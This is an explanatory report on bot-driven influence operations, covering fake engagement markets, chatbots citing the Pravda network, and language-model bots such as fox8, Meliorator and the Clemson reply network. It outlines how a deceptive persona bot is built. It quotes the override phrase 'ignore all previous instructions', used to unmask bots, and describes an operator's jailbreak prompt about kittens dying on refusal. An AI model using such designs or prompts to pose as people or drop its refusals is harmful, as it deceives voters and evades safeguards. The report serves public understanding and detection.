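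Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, cited Pravda sites, and just four used them to support a falsehood. About a third of the other 30 presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it some undeserved credibility. Gemini produced about two thirds of the false answers but never cited a Pravda site, so links to the network cannot explain most of the errors.

All the citations came in response to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The three questions on widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced none of them. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only Pravda's version.

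This explanation is compatible with deliberate seeding, because a network that publishes enough about an obscure subject can become the main source on it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda works this way, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. An operation that wanted to exploit gaps in coverage would concentrate on them. Their argument about the operators' intentions is reasonable, but the user who asks about Armenian laboratories may get a Pravda link either way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* points out that gaps also open briefly after sudden events, before journalists have published anything. Search engines had the same weakness in the 2010s.

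Later NewsGuard audits covered false claims in the news generally, so they reveal little about Pravda. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the share of chatbot answers with false information rose from 18 to 35 percent in a year. Over that year, chatbots also stopped declining questions about the news, which gave them more chances to be wrong. NewsGuard's *Reports* put the rate above 28 percent for 11 tools in January 2026.

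A narrower NewsGuard test in late April 2026 covered the free version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims 15 percent of the time and cited Russian state-affiliated media in each of those answers, according to the Italian news site Decode39. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources in 4 percent of comparable cases. But the new test used only ten Russian claims, so a few answers could account for much of the increase.

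These percentages don't show whether chatbots are worse than an ordinary web search, the alternative for most people. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the two. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time.

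When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only complete failures, in which a chatbot's answer did not challenge the claim at all or every relevant link on the first page of search results repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search results. The AI summaries that now appear above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Google objected that few people would ask such questions. Nobody outside the AI companies has good data on what users ask, so we don't know how many people receive these false answers.

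Ordinary state media provide the clearest sign that the volume of state-approved text can influence AI systems. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked language models about China's government and leaders in both Chinese and English. The answers were more favourable in Chinese, and the study found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. Governments in such countries can limit what others publish as well as add their own material, whereas Pravda's operators cannot limit what others publish in English.

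Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers on such topics.

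## How do simple bots make a cause look more popular than it is?

Amplifier bots make a cause look popular by adding likes, shares and views to its posts and followers to its accounts. They can do this even for an aggregator account whose posts nobody reads. A campaign that uses these bots to pass off its own activity as spontaneous public support is astroturfing, a term taken from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass.

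Suppose a group in Millbrook opposes a new bus lane, and its post about it has ten likes. The organiser visits a website that sells engagement, pastes in a link to the post, chooses a package of likes and shares, and pays. The seller's software then makes a series of fake accounts like or share the post. The organiser needs no technical skill and never sees the bots.

### From fake likes to real attention

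Purchased likes can attract people directly. Someone who sees 1,000 likes under the post may assume that many residents object to the bus lane, and may read the post or share it for that reason. The count does not show who the 1,000 were. An apparent majority may or may not also change people's opinions of the bus lane.

Fake likes can also work through a platform's ranking system, the software that selects and orders the posts in each user's feed. Platforms keep the details secret, but these systems generally use the reactions a post has already received to predict whether other users will react to it. In a much simplified version, the system shows each new post to 500 users, and shows it to another 10,000 if at least 5 percent of the first group like it:

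1. Without bots, 10 of the 500 users like the bus lane post. That is 2 percent, so the post goes no further.
2. With 30 bots that view and like the post, it has 40 likes from 530 accounts, or 7.5 percent. The system shows it to 10,000 more people.
3. If those people like it at the original rate of 2 percent, it gains 200 likes. The overall rate falls to 2.3 percent, and the system stops promoting it.

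Thirty fake likes therefore gained the post 10,000 real viewers, but the post would spread further only if it interested them. The two effects can also combine, since some of those viewers may like the post because it already has 40 likes. A platform can weaken the tactic by giving little weight to likes from new or suspicious accounts, though outsiders cannot see how much it does this.

Shares also put a post in front of the sharing account's followers, but this achieves little if the followers are bots too. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts. The analysis found that amplifier bots typically formed dense, closed groups, with most of their connections to one another. A post can collect thousands of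 shares in such a group without reaching any voters.

### Flooding a hashtag

Bots can also make a cause look less popular by burying its supporters' posts. The operator has many accounts post irrelevant material under the supporters' hashtag, so anyone who looks it up finds mostly bot posts. If people post under a hashtag 12 times a minute and bots post 600 times, a reader has to scroll past about 50 bot posts for every real one.

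One example comes from Russia, where people used Twitter to discuss the results of the December 2011 parliamentary election. Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012), in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, found that an unknown attacker had used 25,860 fraudulent accounts to send 440,793 tweets into these conversations. This averaged about 17 tweets per account, so no account had to be conspicuously active. The attacker had obtained the accounts from the market that supplies spammers and ran them through hijacked computers around the world. The operation was therefore a botnet in both the older sense, a network of hijacked computers, and the newer one, a network of bot accounts.

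During the Syrian protests of spring 2011, automated accounts flooded the hashtag #Syria with posts that included photographs of the country and old sports results, as Jillian York described in the *Guardian* that April. A moderator who looked at one of these posts would have found nothing objectionable. The Syrian botnet that Abokhodair and colleagues later studied also posted irrelevant material and stayed active for 35 weeks.

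Flooding works best on platforms that list the newest posts first, because new posts push the others down. Thomas and colleagues found that ranking Twitter search results by relevance instead of recency reduced the effect of the Russian attack on people looking for election news. But fake likes and shares can distort a ranked list, so a platform that switches from chronological order to ranking protects itself against flooding but becomes more exposed to fake engagement.

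### Scripted repliers and the people behind them

A post with thousands of likes and no replies can look odd, so an operator can use a bot to add scripted replies. The bot can also spread a message in conversations that other people started. An operator who wanted to discourage postal voting might have a program search for "postal vote" every few minutes and answer each match with a claim that such votes go missing. To avoid posting identical text, the program could combine one of four greetings, one of five claims and one of three closing lines, which gives 60 versions.

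A well-known early Twitter bot, @AI_AGW, defended the scientific consensus that humans are causing climate change. The software developer Nigel Leck wrote it, and *MIT Technology Review* described it in 2010. Every five minutes it searched for several hundred phrases common among people who deny that consensus, and it replied with prepared answers to their arguments.

Scripts usually fail when the other person continues the conversation. If a woman answers the postal voting bot with "I'm housebound, so how else would I do it?", the bot does not respond because she has not used the keyword. If she writes "I need a postal vote because I'm housebound", she gets another warning about missing votes, perhaps with a different greeting.

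A hybrid account can get around this by having software send the opening replies and alert a person to take over when somebody answers. Suppose it sends 2,000 replies a day and 100 people respond. At two minutes each, a person can deal with those 100 in under three and a half hours, whereas writing all 2,000 openings would take about 67 hours. The woman who asked about voting from home would get a relevant answer and would have good reason to think a person had written to her from the start.

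Before language models, operators had few alternatives to this division of labour. Assenmacher and colleagues thought hiring people to run several fake accounts each would have been much cheaper than developing software that could hold a conversation.

### What operators could buy before capable language models

Assenmacher and colleagues based this judgement on their survey of bots for sale and free code. Around the time of the 2017 German parliamentary election, they examined online markets on the open web and the darknet, which people reach through anonymising software. They recorded 1,102 goods from sellers that offered at least one item related to social bots.

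About 20 percent of the goods offered simple amplification, such as likes or shares. Another 14 percent offered followers or automated following, and 2 percent advertised "intelligent" functions. Just over half served unrelated criminal purposes, such as spreading malware, and most of the rest were compromised or fake accounts with no stated function. Among the goods advertised for manipulation, roughly 19 in 20 offered likes, shares, followers or automated following.

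Few of the 21 goods labeled "intelligent" fit that description. The darknet had two tutorials on building chatbots and one service that posted random comments on Instagram. Most of the 18 items on the open web supplied comments for Instagram or YouTube.

The researchers also collected the descriptions of 45,018 public code repositories created between April 2008 and June 2019. Only 134 of them, or 0.3 percent, matched search terms related to artificial intelligence. Of those 134, 37 contained no usable code, 23 were for detecting bots, and 42 did something else, such as distributing cat pictures.

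The other 32 concerned chat, and four of those used fixed rules to pick from messages that people had written. Sixteen used small neural networks that predicted the next word or character, but their output was often ungrammatical or made no sense, and the code did not post it anywhere. Other bots in the collection used Markov chains, a simpler technique that chooses each word based on which words have followed the current one in a sample text. A Markov chain trained on a politician's speeches might produce "our borders are our children are our future", because each pair of words is plausible but the program doesn't track the sentence as a whole.

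Assenmacher and colleagues acknowledged that their survey of public code and open markets could not show what a secret service had built for itself. But it gives a good picture of the bots available to other users before there were capable language models.

The mix of free code and paid goods also varied by platform. Telegram, which had an open API for bots, accounted for 52 percent of the repositories but a small share of the goods on sale. Facebook and Instagram were harder to automate and had a much larger share of the goods than of the free code. Restricting an API may therefore lead people to buy bots they would otherwise have built, without ending the supply.

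### What fake engagement costs now

Sellers of likes are still in business despite the arrival of language models. In the latest of NATO's regular tests, between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published 126 posts on non-political subjects from 28 fake accounts of their own and bought engagement for them from ten sellers. They received about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views, which they traced to 30,011 fake accounts.

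The whole purchase cost no more than a few hundred euros. The report gives a total of €252 both for this purchase and for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the figures may be a mistake. Ten euros bought 156,000 views on X, or more than 150 for a cent. Fake accounts on Instagram and X cost about a cent each.

The researchers checked the accounts after five weeks and the engagement after four:

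| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russian network) | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4 percent of the accounts, compared with 13 percent in 2024. This is an improvement, but the average gives each platform equal weight, and the individual rates ranged from 4 to 96 percent. Removing an account also does not necessarily remove its likes. VKontakte deleted nearly all the bots but left most of their engagement in place. Bluesky deleted more than half, yet a month later its posts still showed all the engagement the researchers had bought.

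In politics, speed matters as much as the final removal rate. Sellers delivered about 76 percent of the order within three days, down from 96 percent a year earlier. The slowdown suggests that platforms are resisting more, but a campaign that bought likes in the last week before a vote would still have most of them by polling day. Reporting the bots had little effect, since no platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts that the researchers reported, and X removed 2.5 percent.

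The advertising test may be more worrying. The researchers bought ready-made fake accounts, used them to place advertisements and received 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130. These views came through the platforms' own advertising systems, so many were probably from real people, whereas paying for bot views only raises the number under a post.

The same bots also promoted other customers' content. Most of it was commercial, including many cryptocurrency scams, but some was political. On X, bots reposted criticism of the Democratic Party, and on Bluesky they followed accounts that criticised Donald Trump. Others followed Indian politicians, or pages that praised China's armed forces. This does not prove that any of these politicians or governments paid for the service. A supporter could have bought it, and sellers may also have their bots follow popular accounts so that the bots look like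 ordinary users.

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced some of the sellers' cryptocurrency payments. One seller, apparently based in Russia, received about $265,000 in 681 payments between September 2023 and October 2025, an average of roughly $390 each. Its income was high in 2024, when many countries held elections, and fell sharply afterwards. This could reflect political demand, although the payments do not show what the customers bought.

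### Does amplification make posts more visible?

The NATO test measured whether platforms removed fake engagement, but not whether that engagement brought in real readers. Studies of Twitter provide some evidence on this.

*The Spread of Low-Credibility Content by Social Bots* (Shao et al., 2018) analysed about 14 million tweets from ten months in 2016 and 2017. The tweets linked to some 400,000 articles from websites that often published false or misleading stories. Using Botometer, the detector Pew also relied on, the researchers classed 6 percent of the accounts as likely bots, and these accounts posted 31 percent of the tweets.

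Likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter, before it had spread. They also tended to mention users with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that linked to a false claim about millions of votes by illegal immigrants. People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted each other.

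These findings are consistent with bots giving an article an early push, but they do not prove it. A program that posts every new article from a website will do so within seconds of publication, whether or not its posts have any effect. Operators may also choose stories that would have spread anyway. Shao and colleagues calculated that retweeting would fall steeply without the accounts most likely to be bots, but the calculation assumes that someone who retweeted a bot would not have found the same article elsewhere. It also depends on Botometer's classifications, and estimates of how many accounts were bots in 2016 vary a good deal.

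González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) reported a less alarming result in *Bots Are Less Central Than Verified Accounts During Contentious Political Events*. They studied millions of tweets about the 2017 Catalan independence referendum and the 2018 "yellow vest" protests in France, and compared how much attention different kinds of account received. Verified accounts were significantly more visible than unverified bots, but bots attracted more attention than ordinary, unverified people. At the time, Twitter verified mainly public figures and organisations whose identity it had checked, while X now sells the badge to subscribers.

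The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Shao and colleagues looked at how many tweets bots posted and when, and bots can easily post early and often. González-Bailón and De Domenico looked at who received attention, which is much harder for an operator to control. A bot may still help a story spread by bringing it to the notice of a prominent account, which was presumably the purpose of the bot that kept mentioning Trump.

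### Inflated view counts before the 2026 US midterms

A recent Russian operation also combined fake popularity with appeals to prominent users. *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report of 16 October 2026 that Russian operators were using large numbers of bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. AI-made clips showed actors and musicians, including Robert De Niro and Cher, attacking the Democrats, and some promoted the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals.

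The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) had described 16 videos with that hashtag a month earlier. The videos carried CNN's logo and appeared in at least eight posts on X on 11 and 12 September. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, linked the accounts to a network it calls Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting doll. Other researchers call the network Operation Overload.

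In *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, Nazari and Smirnova studied the network's campaign against Sweden's governing parties in August 2026. They found that it uses two sets of accounts on X. A "seed" account publishes a video with a one-sentence caption and tags a long list of news organisations. Amplifier accounts then add likes, reposts and views. The accounts often publish or promote a single item and then fall silent, so suspending one afterwards does little to hinder the operators.

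The most detailed evidence of inflated views comes from the network's campaign before the German state elections of September 2026. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found 269 of the campaign's posts on X. One had nine views just after publication and 114,600 a few minutes later. Another, from an account with only two followers, had 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments.

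The low number of likes is weaker evidence than the timing. The advertisements in the NATO test had an even lower rate, about one like per 1,000 views, and many of those views were probably genuine. But an unknown account does not normally gain more than 100,000 viewers within minutes, and when Maristany de las Casas tracked the likes on one post, they all arrived in a single burst within an hour of publication.

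At the price Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid, 114,600 views on X would cost a little over seven euros. It is unknown whether Matryoshka's operators buy from such sellers. In *The Matryoshkas operation has been activated*, Antibot4Navalny told the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz that the roughly 100,000 views on most of the network's X posts were probably artificial, and suggested click farms as one source. Some of the "bots" behind these numbers may be people paid to click.

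If most of the viewers are fake, the view counts must serve some purpose other than persuading them. One likely purpose is to attract press coverage. A journalist who is tagged in a post with 200,000 views may conclude that it is spreading and needs debunking, and the resulting article introduces the claim to people who would not otherwise have seen it. Nazari and Smirnova found that the operators had also sent the Swedish videos directly to a Danish fact-checking organisation. High view counts may also please whoever pays for the operation, although there is no direct evidence of that.

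Platforms can make this tactic much less effective. Bluesky now generally removes the network's posts before many people see them, according to Nazari and Smirnova. X took six days to remove the Swedish videos, after first rejecting the researchers' complaint. During the German campaign, X seemed to restrict some of the amplifier accounts but often left the seed accounts online, so real users could still find and share the videos.

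Oremus and Jiménez (2025), in *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID*, describe an analysis of 135 posts by a Russian fake news network. 134 of the posts largely failed to attract attention, and most of their likes and shares came from bots. The other post, a fake news video about the US Agency for International Development, reached a huge audience after Elon Musk reposted it.

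## How do conversational bots built on language models work, and where have they been found?

A language model writes a conversational bot's replies, while conventional software usually determines whom the bot answers and when.

### The parts of a conversational bot

Suppose someone wants to turn Millbrook against its new bus lane by posing as a local resident. A conversational bot for this purpose would have five parts:

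1. The persona is a short description of an invented person, such as Carol, 52, who works at a garden centre, cares for her mother and thinks the council wastes money. It also covers how she writes.
2. A record of past exchanges keeps Carol consistent. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the program saves her posts and other people's answers, and looks up the relevant ones each time. Without the record, she might mention a son on Monday and say on Thursday that she has no children.
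3. A selection step finds posts for Carol to answer. The program can search for keywords, or ask a language model whether someone like Carol would respond to a given post. If the operator wants her to keep conversations going, the program also checks for replies to her own posts.
4. The language model drafts the reply. The program sends it a single text, called a prompt, that contains the persona, the relevant records, the thread and an instruction, perhaps to argue against the bus lane in fewer than 40 words.
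5. A posting schedule makes Carol's activity look plausible. The program might wait twenty minutes before posting the draft, stay quiet at night and add some chat about gardening.

Suppose a resident writes, "Waited 40 minutes for the number 12 again. If the bus lane fixes that I'm for it, but where will disabled people park?" A scripted bot triggered by the words "bus lane" might reply, "So true! The bus lane will kill our high street. Say NO!" The reply ignores both of her points and treats a hesitant supporter of the bus lane as an opponent.

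Carol's program might post, "The 12 was just as late in the holidays when the road was empty, so I doubt a lane will help. My mum has a disabled permit and nobody can tell her where she'll park." This reply contradicts the point about delays and builds on the worry about parking. The experiences are invented, since the model has no information about the number 12 and Carol has no mother. If the resident asks whom Carol's mother spoke to, the scripted replier does nothing, whereas Carol's program can invent a name and save it for later.

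Bots built on language models can give themselves away. Commercial developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a carelessly written program will post the refusal as if it were the account's reply. Models also sometimes add remarks about their instructions. Strangers' posts go into the same prompt as the operator's instructions, so a model can mistake a post for an instruction. DW reported that some users exposed bots by typing "ignore all previous instructions" followed by a new request. One of them, Toby Muresianu, got a poem from an account that had posed as a disgruntled Democratic voter.

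### The work that people still do

People normally choose the cause, decide which candidates to attack, and write the personas or at least approve them. They also have to obtain accounts and keep the platform from removing them. Some operators check each draft before it is posted.

*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a large industry in China that sells government offices software for monitoring and steering public opinion. Its commenting systems let an administrator assign tasks and talking points, schedule comments, and track each commenter's activity. Some systems also generate text, but most still depend on human operators. Language models are especially useful to these firms for work abroad, because the firms have few staff who write foreign languages well.

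In a simpler arrangement, a person asks a chatbot for ten comments about electricity prices and pastes them into false accounts by hand. This is a borderline case, since software writes the posts but a person runs the accounts. It works more like a sockpuppet than like Carol, as the person has to return to the chatbot for every new answer, while Carol's program can continue all night. News reports about "AI-generated comments" often do not specify which arrangement was used.

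### fox8: a botnet that posted its own refusals

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found one of the first large botnets known to use a language model by searching Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of the accounts were probably not bots. In a sample of 100 that the researchers checked by hand, 76 seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's output.

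However, some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and took their articles from real ones. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to these sites and named the botnet fox8 after one of the sites. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so the operator may have bought or hijacked them.

The accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed a language model had written them. About 81 percent of these were refusals of requests for harmful or negative content. Requests for friendly comments are rarely refused, so this figure does not show that most of the botnet's output was hostile. Another 12 percent came from requests the model could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter. Many of those appeared in replies, which suggests that the operator was using ChatGPT to answer other accounts. The bots also sometimes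 chatted with one another.

On average, 36 percent of a bot's tweets were replies, 38 percent were retweets or quotes, and 26 percent were original posts. The mix was so similar across accounts that Yang and Menczer suspected they all followed a single set of rules, with fixed probabilities for whether an account would post, reply or retweet next. ChatGPT would then supply any text needed.

The fox8 botnet probably had a small audience. Its accounts had 74 followers on average, about 14 of whom were other fox8 bots, and they posted mostly about cryptocurrency rather than politics. The case matters mainly because it showed that someone was already running such bots on a large scale within months of ChatGPT's release. Finding the botnet also took luck, since the search would have missed it if its operator had filtered out the telltale phrase.

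### Meliorator: stored personas and preset actions

On 9 July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. According to court documents, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT had organised the development of the bot farm's software. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later set up an organisation whose members also had access to the bots.

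The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes how the Meliorator software worked. Its control panel had one tab for "souls", the stored personas, and another for "thoughts", the actions a persona could perform. An operator chose a type of persona, and the software filled in details such as a location, political views and a biography. The "thoughts" included liking and reposting other people's posts and commenting on them with videos or links. When X emailed a code to check that an account was genuine, the software read the code on its own mail server and sent it back.

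Meliorator ran three kinds of bot. The first had full profiles and spread most of the material. The second had almost empty profiles and mainly liked posts. The third gained followers through frequent activity, then repeated messages from other accounts. A count of Meliorator's bots would therefore include both detailed personas and accounts that mainly amplified other posts.

The best-documented use of AI in the bot farm, which officials described as "AI-enhanced", was in creating the profiles. There is little evidence that its software, Meliorator, made the accounts converse like people. Three of the Justice Department's four examples of the bot farm's posts were videos of Vladimir Putin. A supposed American constituent sent one of them in reply to a candidate's posts about Ukraine. Meliorator could answer direct messages, but according to the FBI it generally did not, because that would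 have required it to respond in real time.

X suspended the accounts. The two American agencies gave no figures for how many people had seen the posts.

### The Clemson accounts: new replies, but no conversations

*Digital Yard Signs*, by Clemson University researchers Linvill and Warren (2024), documents a network of at least 686 accounts on X that used a language model to reply to people about politics. The accounts posed as conservative Americans and had posted more than 130,000 times since early 2024, always in reply to someone else. They supported Donald Trump, attacked Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, and took sides in five Senate races and one House race. They also replied to posts about sport, probably to look like ordinary users.

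Leaked instructions are unusually good evidence of how these bots worked. In a May 2024 message to a senator, one bot identified itself as "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". The next month the operator switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse less often, which often added comments about its own output. One hockey post ended with a note that the response did not repeat anything from the original tweet. Another post included a note that it followed the instruction not to mention Israel. A program was evidently inserting each person's post into a prompt, along with standing rules that the operator had written.

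A few posts mentioned saving kittens. The operator had apparently copied a prompt that Dolphin's creator had published, which tells the model that a kitten will die every time it refuses a request.

The bots seem to have drafted and posted automatically, since a person who read the drafts would presumably have deleted these notes. But people did work on the profiles, and many of the banner images matched the profile pictures in theme or style. The bots' most important limit was that they never answered replies. They could respond relevantly to a stranger's post, as Carol's program did about the number 12, but could not have handled the resident's next question.

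The accounts had about 24 followers each, most of them apparently fake. By mid-September their posts had received 3,131 likes, roughly one for every 40 posts. But a typical post had several dozen views because it was a reply to a post that people were already reading. If posts averaged 40 views each, the network gained more than five million views, although many people may have seen several of its replies. These modest counts may include more real readers than the inflated totals on the Matryoshka videos.

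In two Republican primaries, the bots supported candidates who lost. The losses give no sign that the bots had a large effect, though they don't rule out a smaller one. Linvill told Axios in 2024 that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year (*AI is already making it easier to spread election lies*). The bots' operator remains unknown, but Linvill and Warren thought a domestic campaign was possible and perhaps likely.

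*PromptPasta*, by the security firm Alethea, describes a similar reply network that promoted Trump during the 2024 election and later praised members of the new administration. Its accounts posted no original messages, and some of their replies were identical. An operator who uses a language model can still post one draft from many accounts, so the text is not always varied.

### GoLaxy: ambitious plans and four confirmed accounts

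GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed 399 pages of its internal documents, which the university has published as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

The documents describe a system called GoPro that would automate much of a propaganda campaign. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), it was meant to follow political events, identify influential people, write material for particular audiences and distribute it through hundreds of bots controlled from one dashboard. GoLaxy claimed to have identified about 3,000 key figures among 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong. Plans for a related project included at least 100 personas that could interact in Mandarin, English and Hoklo, a language many people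 in Taiwan speak.

A system that did all this would go further than the Clemson network, because it would choose whom to influence as well as what to write. But some of the documents are a sales pitch, apparently prepared for the Academy's leaders. They also describe producing convincing accounts in large numbers without alerting the platforms as still a bottleneck. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group that analysed the documents, could confidently attribute only four social media accounts to GoLaxy, whose engineers had followed or befriended two of them.

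Researchers disagree about how far GoLaxy had got. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that it was already running subtle, AI-driven propaganda operations. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the company had run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Ohlberg later judged that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing, and cited research describing the accounts in the files as being at an early stage. These views are partly compatible, since a company can run influence campaigns before its most advanced product works. None of this evidence measures the audience for GoLaxy's accounts.

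### What AI companies have seen

AI companies can see what operators ask their models to do, but outside researchers cannot. In many of the cases these companies have published, people used the model for help and ran the campaign themselves. GBH (2025) reported that OpenAI found Chinese propagandists using ChatGPT to write posts and comments, as well as performance reviews describing this work to their bosses.

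OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a more recent example. The operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments and images that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Apparently false accounts then posted the material on X. The team also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, so software may have run some of the accounts. But people requested the comments, so the case is much closer to the person with ten pasted comments than to Carol.

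Some operations hardly use the model for persuasion. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. They ran a fake research centre, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that much of its published work came from local employees who apparently did not know who employed them. The Iranian operation posted large numbers of AI-written comments, but they seem to have attracted little attention.

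Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described another Russian campaign, in which AI-written posts promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. Those posts, too, appear to have reached relatively few people.

Anthropic found that a business selling influence campaigns used Claude both to write content and to decide when its bot accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts, based on each account's political persona. This is much stronger evidence of automation than AI-written text alone, because the operator no longer had to choose each action.

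These reports probably underrepresent the most automated operations. A company sees only the use of its own models, and an operator planning to run hundreds of accounts has a good reason to choose a model that no company monitors. The Clemson network's operator switched to one such model, Dolphin. An influence operation linked to Chinese law enforcement ran two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own equipment. It also relied heavily on people, and an internal report mentioned 300 operators in one province.

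Technical difficulty is unlikely to limit these operations now. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it covered, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Replying to political posts is much simpler than hacking, and researchers at the University of Zurich have already tested undisclosed language-model accounts on Reddit. In an AI swarm, many such accounts would coordinate with one another.

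### The 2026 US midterms

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, reports again described very different kinds of activity as the work of bots. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) stated that most "Kremlinbots" were now AI chatbots programmed with Kremlin narratives, and that Russia was creating them by the thousands. But the campaigns the article describes relied on fake videos of celebrities, made with generative AI, and on inflated view counts, which do not require a bot that can write.

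WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported an analysis of Georgia's race for governor by Cyabra, which also examined amplifier bots for NATO's researchers. At times, including the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts that Cyabra classed as inauthentic. Hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another in the same conversations.

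That timing suggests software, but not necessarily a language model, since scripted bots can reply with the same timing. The "inauthentic" accounts may also include sockpuppets, which are run by people. Like Pew's count of links, the figure does not measure how many people saw the posts. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts or why they attacked both candidates. Rajiv Garg, a professor at Emory University, told the station that an operator may simply want to create division and uncertainty.

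Some of the clearest examples of AI in the campaign were tools that did not hide that they were AI. In late October a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's conversational AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. AI programs also helped write Community Notes on X. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes building such a program to correct election rumours, and found that X itself ran the six AI notewriters that dominated the system.

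### Grok: a conversational bot with a label

The chatbot Grok has its own account on X and answers in public when users tag it. It is a conversational social bot, but it does not pretend to be a person. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads in which Grok took part between March and early October 2025, containing about 1.1 million posts.

Users often asked Grok to settle political arguments. One asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates it would choose on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". Users also often asked about the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. An openly labelled bot can therefore take sides on a political question in public, as Carol does, but Grok's users know they are reading a chatbot's answer.

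Migliarini and colleagues also compared reactions to Grok's posts and people's posts. They left out the first post in each thread, which usually attracts far more attention than the replies, and used a statistical model to compare posts within the same thread. Grok's posts received 8.3 percent fewer likes and 37.5 percent fewer replies than people's. The gaps are larger in the simple averages (38.8 likes for Grok against 54.5 for people, and 2.55 replies against 4.48), but those also reflect differences between popular and obscure threads, so the comparison within threads is fairer.

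Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity discourage people from engaging with it. Another possible reason is that people often have nothing more to say once Grok has answered their question. The results do not show how much attention a bot loses by being labelled as one, because Grok also differs from people in other ways. It mostly answers requests, whereas an undisclosed persona can choose threads where an argument is likely and write in an angry or personal style.

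Contrary to the general pattern, users quoted Grok's posts slightly more often than people's (0.68 times on average, compared with 0.55), perhaps because they wanted to use its answers as evidence in other arguments.

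## Can people tell conversational bots from human users?

In a short exchange, people often cannot tell a well-instructed conversational bot from a person. They also mistake real users for bots. Software trained on thousands of examples does much better, because it detects patterns in wording that a reader of one post would miss.

### Turing's imitation game

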